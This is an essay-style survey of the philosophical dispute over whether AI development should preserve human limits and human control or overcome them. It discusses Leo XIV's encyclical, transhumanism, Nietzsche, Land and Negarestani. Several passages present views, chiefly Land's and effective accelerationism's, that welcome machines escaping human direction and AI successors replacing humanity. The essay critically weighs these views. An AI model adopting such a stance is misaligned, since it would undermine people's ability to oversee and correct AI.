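# Human limits and AI development: whether to preserve them or go beyond them

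## What does it mean to treat humanity as a limit on AI development?

The development of artificial intelligence (AI) has revived a dispute about how far present-day humans should determine what comes after them. Some people think AI development should preserve, for their own sake, certain human limits, human control over machines or the survival of the species (the Preserving view). Others think such limits are obstacles that AI and other technology may, or should, remove (the Overcoming view). The dispute draws on theology, evolutionary biology, Friedrich Nietzsche's philosophy and Silicon Valley politics, and its participants often use one word to mean several different things.

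Pope Leo XIV holds that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". That view fits the subject of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The English philosopher Nick Land wrote in *Meltdown* (1994), "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." *Meltdown* is a dense and deliberately feverish text about markets and machines that escape human direction.

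Leo's sentence is a rule and Land's is a forecast, so a reader could accept both and believe that people will disappear but ought not to. Leo and Land disagree about whether the loss would matter. In the same text as his forecast, Land calls man "a problem, drag" on the growth of capital. He uses "Human Security System" for the institutions and habits of thought that protect humanity from what would dissolve it. He sides with whatever would disable them, while Leo wants that protection to hold.

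### What "limit" can mean

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "limit", which can refer to the human condition, restrictions on machines, or the survival of the species.

The limits of the human condition are the bounds on what a human being can be or do, such as mortality, dependence on a body and finite intelligence. A drug that doubled the healthy lifespan would loosen one of them, whether or not AI helped discover it. Not every hardship is a limit in this sense. When the British biologist Julian Huxley, in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), called on humanity to transcend itself, he had in mind poverty, disease and overwork, and the fact that even the luckiest people live "far below capacity". His remedies included better education, less ugly towns, a population policy and the teaching of spiritual techniques. Most of these would bring people closer to their existing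 limits without moving those limits.

Limits on AI restrict what AI systems may do, how fast developers build them or who controls them. For example, a rule might require a doctor to approve every treatment an AI system proposes. Such rules apply to machines and the companies that make them, so a society can tighten them while it loosens the limits of the human condition. A laboratory could keep an AI system under strict supervision and use it to work on ageing. In *Meltdown*, Land sympathises with an AI under such restrictions. It emerges chained up in "Asimov-ROM", a reference to the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and "Turing cops" are waiting for it, a reference to the police who guard against runaway machines in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

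Human survival can also limit what anyone may do, by ruling out any outcome in which no people remain. Suppose a developer could create a future with flourishing machine minds but no humans. Someone who treats survival as a limit would reject that future however well the machines fared. This requirement is weaker than it may seem. It would still be met if people lived in comfort but had lost control, with AI systems making every important decision.

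The limit is also vague because it leaves open who counts as human. Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but in the next sentence he looked forward to a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct human relative known from fossils several hundred thousand years old. If descendants that different still count as human, the limit permits almost any change that comes about through human descent, but if they don't, it rules out the future Huxley hoped for.

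For this reason, the Preserving and Overcoming views are better understood as positions on a particular limit than as two camps with fixed members. Someone can want to abolish ageing and still want human beings to keep final authority over machines. The Preserving view also depends on motive. It treats what it protects as a goal in itself, whereas many people support restrictions on AI only as a means, for instance until engineers know how to make a system safe. They may back the same law as someone who holds the Preserving view, then disagree about keeping it once the engineers succeed.

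### The terms and their history

In this debate, humanism is the older outlook from which the others depart. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian of ideas Dunér (2025) describes the traditional humanist as someone who sees a core essence or potential in the human being. An evolutionary view instead treats humans as a work in progress, and Huxley tried to hold on to both views.

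Huxley did so under the name of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the limits of the human condition. According to Dunér, he chose the word in February 1951, when he sketched what he called a new religion for the future. He was already famous by then, as a founder of modern evolutionary theory and the first head of UNESCO. He used the sketch in a public lecture the same year, and the essay followed in 1957. Several scholarly articles mistakenly date his use of the word to 1927. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) corrects this to the 1951 lecture. It also traces the word through writing on evolution from the 1930s onwards, so Huxley probably popularized the word rather than coining it.

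A new transhumanist movement arose in the mid-1970s, and its members seldom discuss Huxley at length. Dunér defines today's transhumanism as a philosophy and social movement which holds that fundamentally improving the human condition through science and technology is possible and desirable. She adds that transhumanists seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. They could achieve this second aim without the first, since intelligent life could evolve beyond the human form with no humans left to benefit.

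A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed the human range, whether it descends from humans or was built. Posthumanism is harder to define. Some writers use the word for the hope or expectation that such beings will exist. In literary and cultural theory, it usually means a criticism of humanism for putting humans at the centre of everything, which doesn't depend on new technology.

Land developed his version of the future at the University of Warwick, where he taught philosophy. In spring 1994 he gave "Meltdown" as a talk at a conference called "Virtual Futures". According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he spoke at ten in the morning to an audience mostly worn out from a rave the night before. His circle became the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, its members included its co-founder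 Sadie Plant and the writers Kodwo Eshun and Mark Fisher. They read cyberpunk fiction alongside French philosophy. Land took from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whom he quotes in "Meltdown", the suggestion that the revolutionary course might be to go further with the movement of the market instead of withdrawing from it. He left Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai.

Benjamin Noys, a left-wing critic of accelerationism, brought the name into use later, in 2010. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking in order "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". This definition fits the left-wing accelerationists who published manifestos in the 2010s, but it fits Land badly, because he has long believed that "capitalism is AI" (quoted by d'Ancona), and that belief gives no reason to expect anything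 beyond capitalism. A looser definition covers both by treating accelerationism as a family of views that technological and capitalist change should go faster, with branches that disagree about why and for whom. All of these views are distinct from the white-supremacist use of the word, in which, as Noys notes, people on the very far right commit violent acts to accelerate social conflict.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the branch closest to the AI industry. It has been prominent since 2023 and favours fast and largely unrestricted AI development. Noys places it in the upper levels of the corporate world and traces some of its ideas to Land and some to science fiction. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Land one of the "patron saints" of his own techno-optimism, though d'Ancona, who reports this, adds that Land would firmly deny being an optimist. Land expected nothing human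 to remain in the future that Andreessen promises will be better.

The idea of human-centred AI comes from designers, companies and regulators. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) collects definitions from all three groups. The computer scientist Yvonne Rogers wants systems that enhance human capacities instead of replacing people through automation. IBM's researchers speak of augmenting human abilities and preserving human control. A European Union document bases the idea on human dignity and the "unique and inalienable moral status" of the human being. In such texts, "enhancement" means that a person works better with a good tool, not that they live longer or have an altered brain, so a supporter of human-centred AI may have no opinion on transhumanism.

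Guest sorts the uses of the term into four themes: supporting human skills without displacing them or violating rights, building systems that embody values such as transparency, using human behaviour as a benchmark, and studying AI with methods from psychology. The benchmark theme fits poorly with the aim of not replacing people, because a system that performs at human level could take a person's job.

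Guest herself thinks the label "human-centred" excludes nothing. She counts as AI any relationship in which people hand over some of their cognitive labour to a machine or an algorithm, so all AI already involves human beings, often workers whom the user never sees. Even a pocket calculator qualifies, and it harms a child who has not learned to add, because the child never acquires the skill. This is a fair complaint about the phrase, but it does less to settle the dispute over limits, since a system may depend on human labour at every step and still leave the people concerned with no control over it.

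The most recent text is the encyclical itself, which Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026. The Vatican points out that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on capital and labour. The date suggests that the Pope regards AI as a social upheaval on the scale of industrial capitalism and thinks the Church should respond to it in a similar way.

### Where the positions cross

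The table below groups people by whether they welcome human enhancement and whether they want humans to keep control of AI. Enhancement here means technology that would take human capacities beyond the human range, which excludes ordinary medicine.

| | Human control of AI kept | Human control of AI given up |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancement welcomed** | Nick Bostrom; Huxley, by extension | Effective accelerationism; Land, in part |
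| **Enhancement refused** | Leo XIV | No clear example |

The dispute has more than two sides, because someone can support human enhancement and still want AI restrained. Bostrom is the clearest example. He is a philosopher and transhumanist, one of the writers Dunér cites for her definition of the movement, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about how humans might keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. He sees no inconsistency in this, and there is none, since a person who hopes to live for several centuries has more to lose from an AI catastrophe than most people do.

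Grouping Huxley with him is an inference, because there was no AI industry to control in 1957. But Huxley described humanity as the "managing director" of evolution on Earth, a job it cannot refuse. It is hard to see how a managing director could hand the whole firm over to machines and still be doing that job.

E/acc belongs in the other cell of the top row. Noys reports that it wants AI to develop without regulation so that people can transcend "the meat", Gibson's word for the body. Land fits this cell only in part. He gives up control of AI without hesitation, but his attitude to enhancement is less clear. *Meltdown* is full of implants, altered DNA and skin that merges with machinery, but these changes improve nobody. They are stages in the dissolution of the human being. Land welcomes the alteration of the body but takes no interest in whether the person is better off.

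Leo is in the bottom row because of the word "surpassed". If nobody may surpass the human person, then that person is not an early version of something better. An encyclical about safeguarding that person from the effects of AI also makes sense only if humans can still direct what AI does. The placement is debatable, since a Christian may welcome a great deal of technology that relieves suffering, but Leo clearly seems to reject treating humanity as a stage on the way to something else.

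No well-known writer obviously fits the remaining cell, though the combination is possible. Someone might object to gene editing and brain implants on principle but see AI as office software that people who care about the body needn't worry about. Such a person would give up control by not paying attention, and would be unlikely to write in defense of doing so.

The table does not include human survival, although people in the same cell disagree about it. Noys describes e/acc as aiming to sustain and spread human consciousness through the universe, "or whatever replaces that consciousness". Some supporters may see that replacement as a remote possibility and others may look forward to it, but they would vote the same way on whether to regulate AI companies this year.

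## Is going beyond their limits part of what humans are?

Many defenders of the Overcoming view argue that people have always pushed past the limits they started with, so a society that forbids this goes against human nature. If this is right, someone who wants to keep human beings as they are has misunderstood what human beings are like.

Transhumanists usually offer parts of this argument and leave the reader to join them. Joined up, it runs as follows:

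1. Human beings characteristically exceed the limits they start with.
2. What is characteristic of a kind of being bears on what is good for beings of that kind.
3. Technology, including AI, continues the human activity of exceeding limits.
4. So holding back technology, including AI, frustrates human nature and is to that extent bad for human beings.

Anyone who accepts the premises has a reason to oppose limits on AI, though other reasons could outweigh it.

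### Do people exceed their limits, and does AI help?

The wish to escape the human condition is old. Knoll, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, traces it to the Sumerian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, from about 2000 BC, in which a king searches for a herb that grants eternal life. The king fails, and stories like his are better evidence that people want to exceed their limits than that they succeed.

People go beyond their own limits all the time. A woman who learns Greek at seventy, for example, can do something she couldn't do at sixty-nine, though other people could already do it. People much more rarely do something that no human could do before. When they do, as with flight, a machine often provides the new ability and the human body stays the same.

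Huxley, as quoted by Knoll, wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realizing new possibilities "of and for" human nature. A possibility "of" human nature seems to be one that people already have but neglect, such as an untrained musical talent, while a possibility "for" human nature could be something quite new. History contains plenty of evidence that people develop neglected abilities, but much less that they acquire abilities foreign to the species, as later transhumanists hope they will.

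The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the first large transhumanist movement in the late 1980s, took a stronger version of the premise from Nietzsche. More (2010), in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, cites a passage in which life tells Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra that it is "that which must always overcome itself". That description applies to every living thing, so it can't explain what is special about restricting humans. Elsewhere Nietzsche attributes the trait to only some humans. According to the philosopher Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, "higher humans" wish to overcome themselves permanently, and Nietzsche's best example of one is Goethe.

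A modest version of the premise still holds. Humans, more than other animals, build on what earlier generations learned and change how they live as a result.

It is harder to say whether technology continues this activity. More concedes that Nietzsche wrote little about technology, but says he did not rule it out. Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, argues that education and genetic enhancement have the same structure, because in both cases parents decide on a child's development before the child can. Nietzsche expected education to bring about a higher kind of being, so someone who favours education for this purpose should also be open to genetic enhancement.

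The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas denied that choosing a child's genome is like raising a child, because the child can later undo the effects of an upbringing but not those of a chosen genome. Sorgner rejects both claims. Someone whose parents arranged for them to be deaf could, with some types of deafness, get an implant and hear. A therapy that silences genes might one day let an adult undo their parents' choice of eye colour. As for upbringing, hardly anyone completely unlearns a mother tongue, and childhood abuse can cause disorders that never heal.

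This weakens Habermas's sharp contrast, although Sorgner admits that the implant doesn't change the genes. It lends little support to the idea of self-overcoming, because in all these cases parents change a child. Sorgner himself distinguishes "heteronomous" enhancement, in which some people decide for others, from "autonomous" enhancement, in which people decide for themselves, and only the second resembles self-overcoming.

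AI raises the same difficulty. A student who learns calculus from an AI tutor can do something new afterwards, but one who has the AI do the homework cannot, like the child with the calculator in Guest's example. A defender can reply that humanity as a whole exceeds a limit whenever an AI system finds a cure, whoever did the thinking. That is fair for cures, which leave people able to do more, but less convincing for a system that takes over a science or a government, because people then live with results they no longer produce or understand. Some uses of AI help people keep going beyond their limits, and others could end this, so the premise that going beyond limits is part of what humans are doesn't support a general case against limits on AI.

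### The dispute over Nietzsche

Zarathustra teaches that man is something to overcome, and he announces the *Übermensch*, or overhuman. He could mean that some humans will become far greater than the rest, or that a different kind of being will come after humans. Transhumanists inherited this ambiguity, and it matters a good deal if that successor might be a machine.

Bostrom thinks transhumanists owe Nietzsche very little. *Transhumanist Nietzsche* (Horvath and Lovász, 2025) quotes at length from Bostrom's 2005 history of the movement, in which he sees only "some surface-level similarities" between Nietzsche's ideas and transhumanism. He argues that Nietzsche was concerned with the growth and refinement of exceptional individuals, whereas transhumanists care about individual liberty and the welfare of everyone, including other sentient beings. He thinks they are probably at least as close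 to the English utilitarian John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche.

Sorgner started the debate in a 2009 article by arguing that Nietzsche and the transhumanists are fundamentally similar. Both think human nature and values change, value science and critical thinking, and want people to enhance themselves. But Sorgner finds that the similarity depends on which concept of the posthuman is used. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary expected a new species, with "transhumans" as the link between it and humans. Bostrom thinks that a posthuman need not belong to a new species and that a person alive today might become posthuman.

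According to Sorgner, Nietzsche held that every species is defined by fixed limits that no member can cross. A new species arises in a single step, once enough higher humans exist and other conditions are right. The overhuman therefore resembles Esfandiary's posthuman and not Bostrom's. This is awkward for an argument from *self*-overcoming, because on Sorgner's reading only the descendants of those who overcome themselves become overhuman.

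Max More replied in January 2010 that Nietzsche's influence on transhumanism, at least, was beyond doubt, because Nietzsche had influenced him. His 1990 essay on transhumanism quotes Zarathustra asking his listeners what they have done to overcome man. More admits that he borrowed selectively. He rejects eternal recurrence, Nietzsche's idea that everything will happen again in exactly the same way, as implausible and opposed to progress. He also accepts that transhumanism need not be Nietzschean. A utilitarian transhumanist must regard lifting up other people as an obligation, while a Nietzschean one might do it out of an overflow of strength.

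Hauskeller (2010) sided with Bostrom in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and argued that the differences are essential. Transhumanists want to make the world better, but Nietzsche wrote that bettering humanity was the last thing he would promise. They want more of what most people already value, such as health, long life and lasting relationships, whereas Nietzsche wanted to overturn accepted values. He named Cesare Borgia, a Renaissance nobleman with a reputation for murder, as a kind of overhuman. Transhumanists can also imagine moving a mind to a computer, while the overhuman knows himself to be "entirely body and nothing else".

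Hauskeller also doubts that the overhuman belongs to the future. He sees the overhuman as an exceptional individual of a kind that has always appeared now and then, strong enough to accept reality with all its suffering and to want nothing different. Such a person would therefore have no use for enhancement.

Sorgner answered his critics that October. Nietzsche described humans as the link between animals and overhumans, which Sorgner thinks can only be a remark about evolution. Nietzsche attacked Darwin over whether living things strive for survival or for power, but he did not deny that species evolve. Sorgner also argues that every Nietzschean idea of the good includes self-overcoming, so even overhumans who could say yes to life would keep setting themselves higher goals.

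Sorgner is less convincing on immortality. He claims that Nietzsche attacked only the Christian afterlife, but Hauskeller had quoted Nietzsche's scorn for immortality "granted to every Peter and Paul", which would apply just as well to a longevity drug for everyone. Sorgner also concedes that Nietzsche despised the ideal of a long, healthy and happy life, which Nietzsche associated with the contemptible "last man". And he finds Nietzsche's politics unappealing, since a small creative class would depend on the labour of everyone else.

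The best evidence about what Nietzsche meant by the overhuman comes from his last books, where he speaks for himself rather than through Zarathustra. Knoll points out that in *The Anti-Christ* Nietzsche asks which type of human people should cultivate, "not what should replace humanity in the order of being", and adds that this type has often appeared already by luck. Knoll also notes that when Zarathustra calls man a rope between animal and overhuman, he is talking to a crowd waiting for a tightrope walker. Nietzsche may have chosen the image more to suit that audience than to describe biology. Knoll still counts Nietzsche as a forerunner of transhumanism, because enhancing human beings was central to his thought, and grants that he may at times have toyed with the idea of a higher species.

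The historian Bohan, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, counts at least eighteen articles and chapters on the subject. She concludes that Nietzsche was a weak forerunner of transhumanism and that scholars have firmly established only one direct line of influence, through More. That seems historically accurate. Horvath and Lovász go further and argue that *amor fati*, Nietzsche's love of what is necessary, rules out reading him as a transhumanist at all. But a limit that medicine can remove is not necessary, so a person could love fate and still take the medicine. Horvath and Lovász also quote Nietzsche's hope that future philosophers will use "breeding and cultivation" to end the rule of chance in history, and admit that its eugenic implications are hard to avoid.

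The passage in *The Anti-Christ* matters most for the argument about AI. It gives readers who agree with Nietzsche a reason to want greater human beings, but not to replace humans with something else.

### Negarestani on being human as following reasons

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani reaches a conclusion close to the transhumanists' without relying on human nature. His two-part essay puts unusual weight on the difference between sentience and sapience. A sentient creature responds to its surroundings. According to *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (Negarestani, 2014), a sapient one can also acknowledge a rule, give reasons and ask for them. A dog may keep off the sofa because it expects a scolding, but a person who keeps off because the sofa belongs to someone else can defend that reason, or give it up if shown that it is a bad one. Negarestani thinks that being human means taking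 part in this practice of giving and asking for reasons.

Whoever makes a commitment also takes on its consequences, including those nobody foresaw. People who declared that all men are equal, for example, took on a commitment about slaves and women that many of them did not want. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, treats humanity as a commitment of this kind. Those who take it seriously must work out its consequences and drop whatever conflicts with them, and in doing so they revise their original picture of the human being. He argues that only reason can assess reason, so the original picture cannot rule out a revision. To describe how revision erases that picture, he borrows Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

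Negarestani applies this to machines. He thinks reasoning can be broken down into simpler abilities that are not yet reasoning. If so, a machine could in principle rebuild it from those abilities. In a later summary, *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, Negarestani (2022) treats "human" as a title that can pass to anything capable of rational authority and responsibility, "whether an animal or a machine". Whoever grants the title must then respect the new holder's freedom. He adds that he now has critical objections to the piece, so it may not be his final view. In 2025 he wrote a reply to Land.

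This is a better argument than the one from human nature, because Negarestani doesn't have to show that a human habit is good before he recommends it. Anyone who asks him for a reason has already joined the practice he describes. But the argument supports less than he suggests. He writes as if perpetual revision were the mark of taking humanity seriously, when reasons may equally lead people to keep a commitment after a hard look. For example, someone who regularly re-examines human control over machines and finds good grounds to keep it each time is also following reasons.

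His definition also leaves out newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage, because they can't give reasons. He could answer that he is defining what is significant about humanity, not who deserves protection. But then someone who wants to protect living people can accept everything he says about the title without changing their position.

### From human nature to human good

The argument from human nature has to infer what is good for people from what they do, and no fact about their behaviour settles what is good for them. People characteristically deceive one another and fight wars, but a treaty that prevents a war doesn't harm them by frustrating their nature.

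A defender can answer that a being's nature is relevant to what is good for it, even if it doesn't settle the question. Solitary confinement is bad for humans partly because they are social animals, and it might be no hardship for an octopus. In the same way, a life with nothing left to attempt may be bad for people because they are strivers. This is the best reply, and it is partly right, since a world in which AI systems had made all human effort pointless would probably be bad for them. But the defender still has to explain why striving is a good part of human nature, like friendship, and not a bad one, like war. Any explanation will have to mention something valuable about striving, and then the appeal to human nature adds little.

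Transhumanists are badly placed to appeal to human nature, because they tend to deny that it is fixed. Sorgner treats every judgement about what is natural as a personal perspective and objects when religious fundamentalists condemn gay marriage as unnatural, so he can hardly condemn limits on AI on the same grounds. According to Bohan, More wrote in 1990 that there is no objective value. Negarestani rejects every attempt to derive what humans ought to do from a human essence, whether biological or divine.

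Huxley comes closest to making the inference. In *New bottles for new wine, essays* (1957), which includes his essay on transhumanism, he calls humanity's job as managing director of evolution an "inescapable destiny" and urges people to believe in it. If he is right that people already steer evolution, they should pay attention to how they do it, but it doesn't follow that they should go beyond the human form, just as running a firm doesn't require always expanding it.

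Sorgner also offers a more candid fallback, suspecting that nobody can ultimately justify the value of the posthuman except to someone whose life the idea makes meaningful, and who thinks, "I wish to be the ancestor of a posthuman." There is nothing wrong with that wish, but only some people have it, so a law that blocked it would frustrate those people rather than human nature.

### The limits people set themselves

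People also set limits on themselves when they take marriage vows, keep fasts, write constitutions that restrain their own governments and agree not to use certain weapons. If what people characteristically do is evidence of what is good for humans, then setting limits counts as much as exploring does. In Christian thought, a person may transcend herself by accepting her limits.

The best reply is that such limits can serve self-overcoming. An athlete keeps to a strict diet in order to run faster. More mentions Nietzsche's "great and rare art" of giving style to one's character. The phrase comes from a section of *The Gay Science* in which Nietzsche praises strong people who enjoy living under a law of their own. Negarestani makes a similar point about "enablement by self-imposed constraints". The rules of a language, for instance, restrict what a speaker can say but also make it possible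 for her to say anything.

This reply saves the premise, but if a self-imposed limit can be part of self-overcoming, so can a limit on AI. Suppose a country forbids AI systems to decide criminal cases because its citizens, like the athlete on her diet, accept a limit in order to improve. They want to remain people who judge one another and to get better at it. An opponent could no longer object to the rule simply because it is a limit, and would have to show that this particular rule holds people back.

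A law still differs from the athlete's diet, because she chooses the diet herself while a law also binds people who voted against it. Sorgner suggests that a state should restrict negative freedom, the freedom to act without coercion, only to preserve freedom, and should lift the restriction once the need has passed. He was worried about a society divided into the genetically enhanced and the rest, but the same test can be applied to AI. It would allow a state to require that people remain able to overrule the machines they depend on, but not to impose a permanent ban whose only purpose was to keep human beings as they are. That would suit many people who favour caution for now, but not someone with the Preserving view.

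### When self-overcoming becomes replacement

A person can overcome her own limits only if she still exists afterwards. A runner does this when she beats her own record, but not when another runner beats it. So an argument for improving human beings does not by itself justify replacing them with AI systems. It is hard to say how much has to survive the change, and the answer seems to differ for a person who changes gradually, an uploaded mind and an AI system that was never human.

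Over two hundred years, a woman might take drugs that stop her ageing, strengthen her memory with an implant and later add senses that no human being has had. She would choose each change, remember her life before it and be able to reverse some of the changes if she regretted them. Bostrom thinks that people might keep their personal identity while becoming posthuman, and it is easy to agree in her case. More's account also fits her, because he describes self-assertion as striving to "become who you are" rather than as an existing self's effort to preserve itself.

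But small steps don't guarantee that she survives. Each change might leave her recognizably the same, while all of them together leave nothing that the young woman remembered or cared about. The change Huxley hoped for, as great as the one from Peking man to us, could happen slowly in one person and still end the person who began it. Her case counts as self-overcoming if she makes the changes for her own reasons and keeps enough of her concerns to judge the result. She can then end up far outside the human range without someone else having replaced her.

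An uploaded mind is harder to judge. Suppose a machine scans a man's brain and a computer then runs a mind with his memories and character. Hauskeller explains that transhumanists find this conceivable because they locate the essence of a person in thinking. Now suppose the scan leaves the man unharmed. He is as mortal as before, while the upload may live for centuries. He has not overcome his limits, and it is hard to see how being killed by the scan would have changed that.

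A defender of uploading can reply that strict identity is not what matters in survival, a view that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The upload remembers the man's childhood, loves his children and wants to finish his work. Perhaps that is everything he had reason to want from a longer life, even if two of him exist for a while. Someone who accepts this reply can call uploading a form of self-overcoming, but Nietzsche could not easily have accepted it if the overhuman is entirely body.

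Sorgner's defence of transhumanism doesn't make uploading any easier to accept. He answers Hauskeller by denying that reason sets humans apart from nature, and he recommends explaining the mind as a product of evolution. Someone who agrees may still believe that a computer could have a mind. But the more a mind depends on a living body, the less reason there is to think that the same person would survive without that body. Until this is settled, a person could reasonably accept the risk only for themselves.

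Finally, suppose a company builds an AI system that surpasses people at everything and runs the world after the last person has died. Some human culture survives in the system because it learned from human writing, but it doesn't have any person's memories or continue any person's life.

Sorgner's wish to be an ancestor suggests a way to call even this self-overcoming. Humanity would overcome itself through its descendants, and one might regard the AI system as a descendant. Parents do sometimes feel that a child has carried them further. But a daughter who surpasses her parents doesn't improve them, and most parents would be appalled to hear that her success had made them dispensable. Humanity is also not a single agent that can decide to step aside, so a few companies that brought about a world without people would be overcoming other people rather than themselves.

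Negarestani makes a more serious attempt by treating "human" as a title that can be transferred. If a machine can reason, it is human in the only sense he thinks important, and humanity in that sense continues. But a machine can gain the title without any person losing it. He derives from the title a duty to respect the freedom of everyone who holds it, including living people, so a machine that pushed them aside would violate that duty. A commentary in Glass Bead describes human reason as reaching for something that may cause the human "to be displaced", then notes that the planets do not revolve around the Earth. The comparison helps to distinguish losing a central place from being eliminated, since astronomers changed only the Earth's supposed position in the universe.

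The fact that human beings like to exceed their limits does not support the belief that AI successors would be justified in taking over because they would live better lives than people do. Someone may still hold that belief, but it is about the worth of the successors.

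## Can limits be good for people?

People may have no duty to exceed their limits, but it doesn't follow that they should keep them. Mortality, illness and a finite mind cause a great deal of misery, so defenders of the Preserving view have to explain what is good about these limits. They usually argue that the limits make other goods possible, such as compassion, love and humility.

The claim that limits can be good for people could mean that some good depends on a limit. Or it could mean that a limit provides one occasion for a good that people might reach in other ways. House fires, for example, give neighbours an occasion to be brave, but nobody would preserve fire hazards for that reason. A limit deserves much more protection if an important good can't exist without it.

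### Leo XIV on compassion and love

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) defends human limits against what he sees as a false picture of the good life, in which people have ever more, are never weak or uncertain, and control everything. He argues that people who accept this picture treat themselves as projects to optimize. They also value intelligence too much and affection, will and commitment too little, which he compares to an ecosystem in which one species spreads at the expense of the others. He would judge a civilization by the care it offers, including small acts such as reading stories to a child or keeping an old person company.

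An atheist could agree with all of this. But so far Leo has defended care, not limits, and people could still care for one another if they lived for three hundred years.

Leo claims that compassion, generosity and worship have their place within human limitations. In his view, people discover how close others are to them when they themselves fall ill, lose someone they love or fail. He concludes that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He says only "often", and he adds that it is right to relieve suffering. He objects to seeing illness, weakness and old age primarily as defects to correct.

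Apart from the mention of worship, this doesn't require religious belief either. According to the National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, nobody needs Christian faith to understand why finitude is essential to being human. The claim about compassion is partly right, because creatures who could never suffer or need help would have no use for it. But compassion requires only some vulnerability, and ageing is just one source of it. A woman whose body never aged could still drown, lose her job or see her marriage fail, and her friends would have plenty of reasons to comfort her.

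Leo's claim about love is harder to answer. He argues that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire, because nobody can love without going through trials. Some transhumanists hope for considerable control over suffering. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes posthumans who might be able to control their own emotions. A widower who could switch off his grief the morning after the funeral might wonder how much he had loved his wife. He could also choose to leave the grief alone, so the danger lies more in using the ability than in having it. Still, both believers and unbelievers have a reason to be wary of this kind of enhancement.

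Leo also thinks people can recognize the inviolable dignity of others because they know weakness themselves. A nurse who was once seriously ill may well see her patients differently. But suffering makes other people bitter or cruel, and Leo acknowledges how cruel humans can be. He quotes the psychiatrist and Auschwitz survivor Viktor Frankl, who described man as the being who invented the gas chambers and also walked into them upright, praying. Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his own image, but a reader who believes in dignity for other reasons can still accept his account of how people come to recognize it.

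### The warning about less worthy lives

Leo argues that if people regard the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful, less desirable or less worthy. They may then start to justify "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the most vulnerable.

This warning is a prediction about psychology and politics that doesn't depend on theology, and there is some historical support for it. Bostrom himself recalls the coercive eugenics programmes that governments ran in the last century with support from both the left and the right. But people can want to get rid of a condition without despising those who have it. Doctors who vaccinate children against polio don't usually think less of adults whom the disease left unable to walk. The warning applies much more to a movement that ranks whole lives by performance than to a clinic that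 offers a treatment people may refuse.

Leo surveys human achievements before stating his rule that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He mentions the founding of the Red Cross in 1863, the abolition of slavery and the Refugee Convention of 1951, and he honours the parents, nurses and volunteers who quietly look after others. A secular reader can take this record as a good reason not to replace humanity, but it is a poor reason not to surpass humanity, since beings kinder than us might have abolished slavery much sooner.

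The rule also seems stricter than the reasoning behind it. Leo says the essence of humanity is the capacity for relationship and love, and he welcomes technology that relieves suffering and opens new possibilities as long as people keep that capacity. By this standard, a man who lived to 150 and still loved his friends would have lost nothing essential.

### Becoming more than human through grace

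Leo thinks people are called to transcend themselves, and that God makes this possible through grace, a gift beyond anything they could achieve themselves. Following Thomas Aquinas, he holds that an infinite distance separates human nature from the life of God. Technology could never close that distance, because any finite gain, such as a thousand more years of life, would leave it infinite. Leo can therefore share the transhumanists' wish for something "more than human" while rejecting their method.

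He takes part of this from *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians advising the Vatican, published with his approval in February 2026. The Commission lists four responses to finitude. People can treat the finite as all there is, escape into a fictitious infinity, try to come to terms with their limits, or live with the tension between finite and infinite in the hope that fulfilment will come as a gift. The Commission recommends the last. It calls transhumanism naive and arrogant presumption, and it regards posthumanism, in its stricter sense, as escapism that devalues the human. But it also warns against resignation, since someone who accepts every limit and weakness forgets how much human beings can do.

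This part of the argument depends entirely on theology. Someone who doesn't believe in God can't accept the fourth response, and so loses Leo's alternative to the technological route. Leo compares technology with grace and finds it a poor substitute. An unbeliever compares it with staying roughly as we are, so it looks much better to her. She can keep only Leo's smaller point that a mistake can change a person deeply, whereas for an algorithm it is just a flaw to correct.

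### Sandel on talents as gifts

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel gives a secular argument for leaving some things unchosen. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) tries to explain why many people feel uneasy about using genetics to choose a child's height or to improve memory and muscles. One explanation is that enhancement makes effort pointless and turns people into mechanisms. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, Sandel replies that the deeper danger is an excess of agency, a "drive to mastery" that leads people to forget that their abilities are partly gifts and never wholly their own doing, however hard they work.

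Sandel denies that the idea of a gift has to be religious, even though gifts usually come from someone. In a passage that Macmillan reprints, he says that three things would change if people could make themselves: humility, responsibility and solidarity. Parents learn humility, and to be "open to the unbidden", by caring deeply about children they could not choose. Responsibility would expand because people would decide what used to be left to luck. Solidarity would suffer because successful people who put their talents down to luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky, and they would lose that reason if they thought they had designed themselves.

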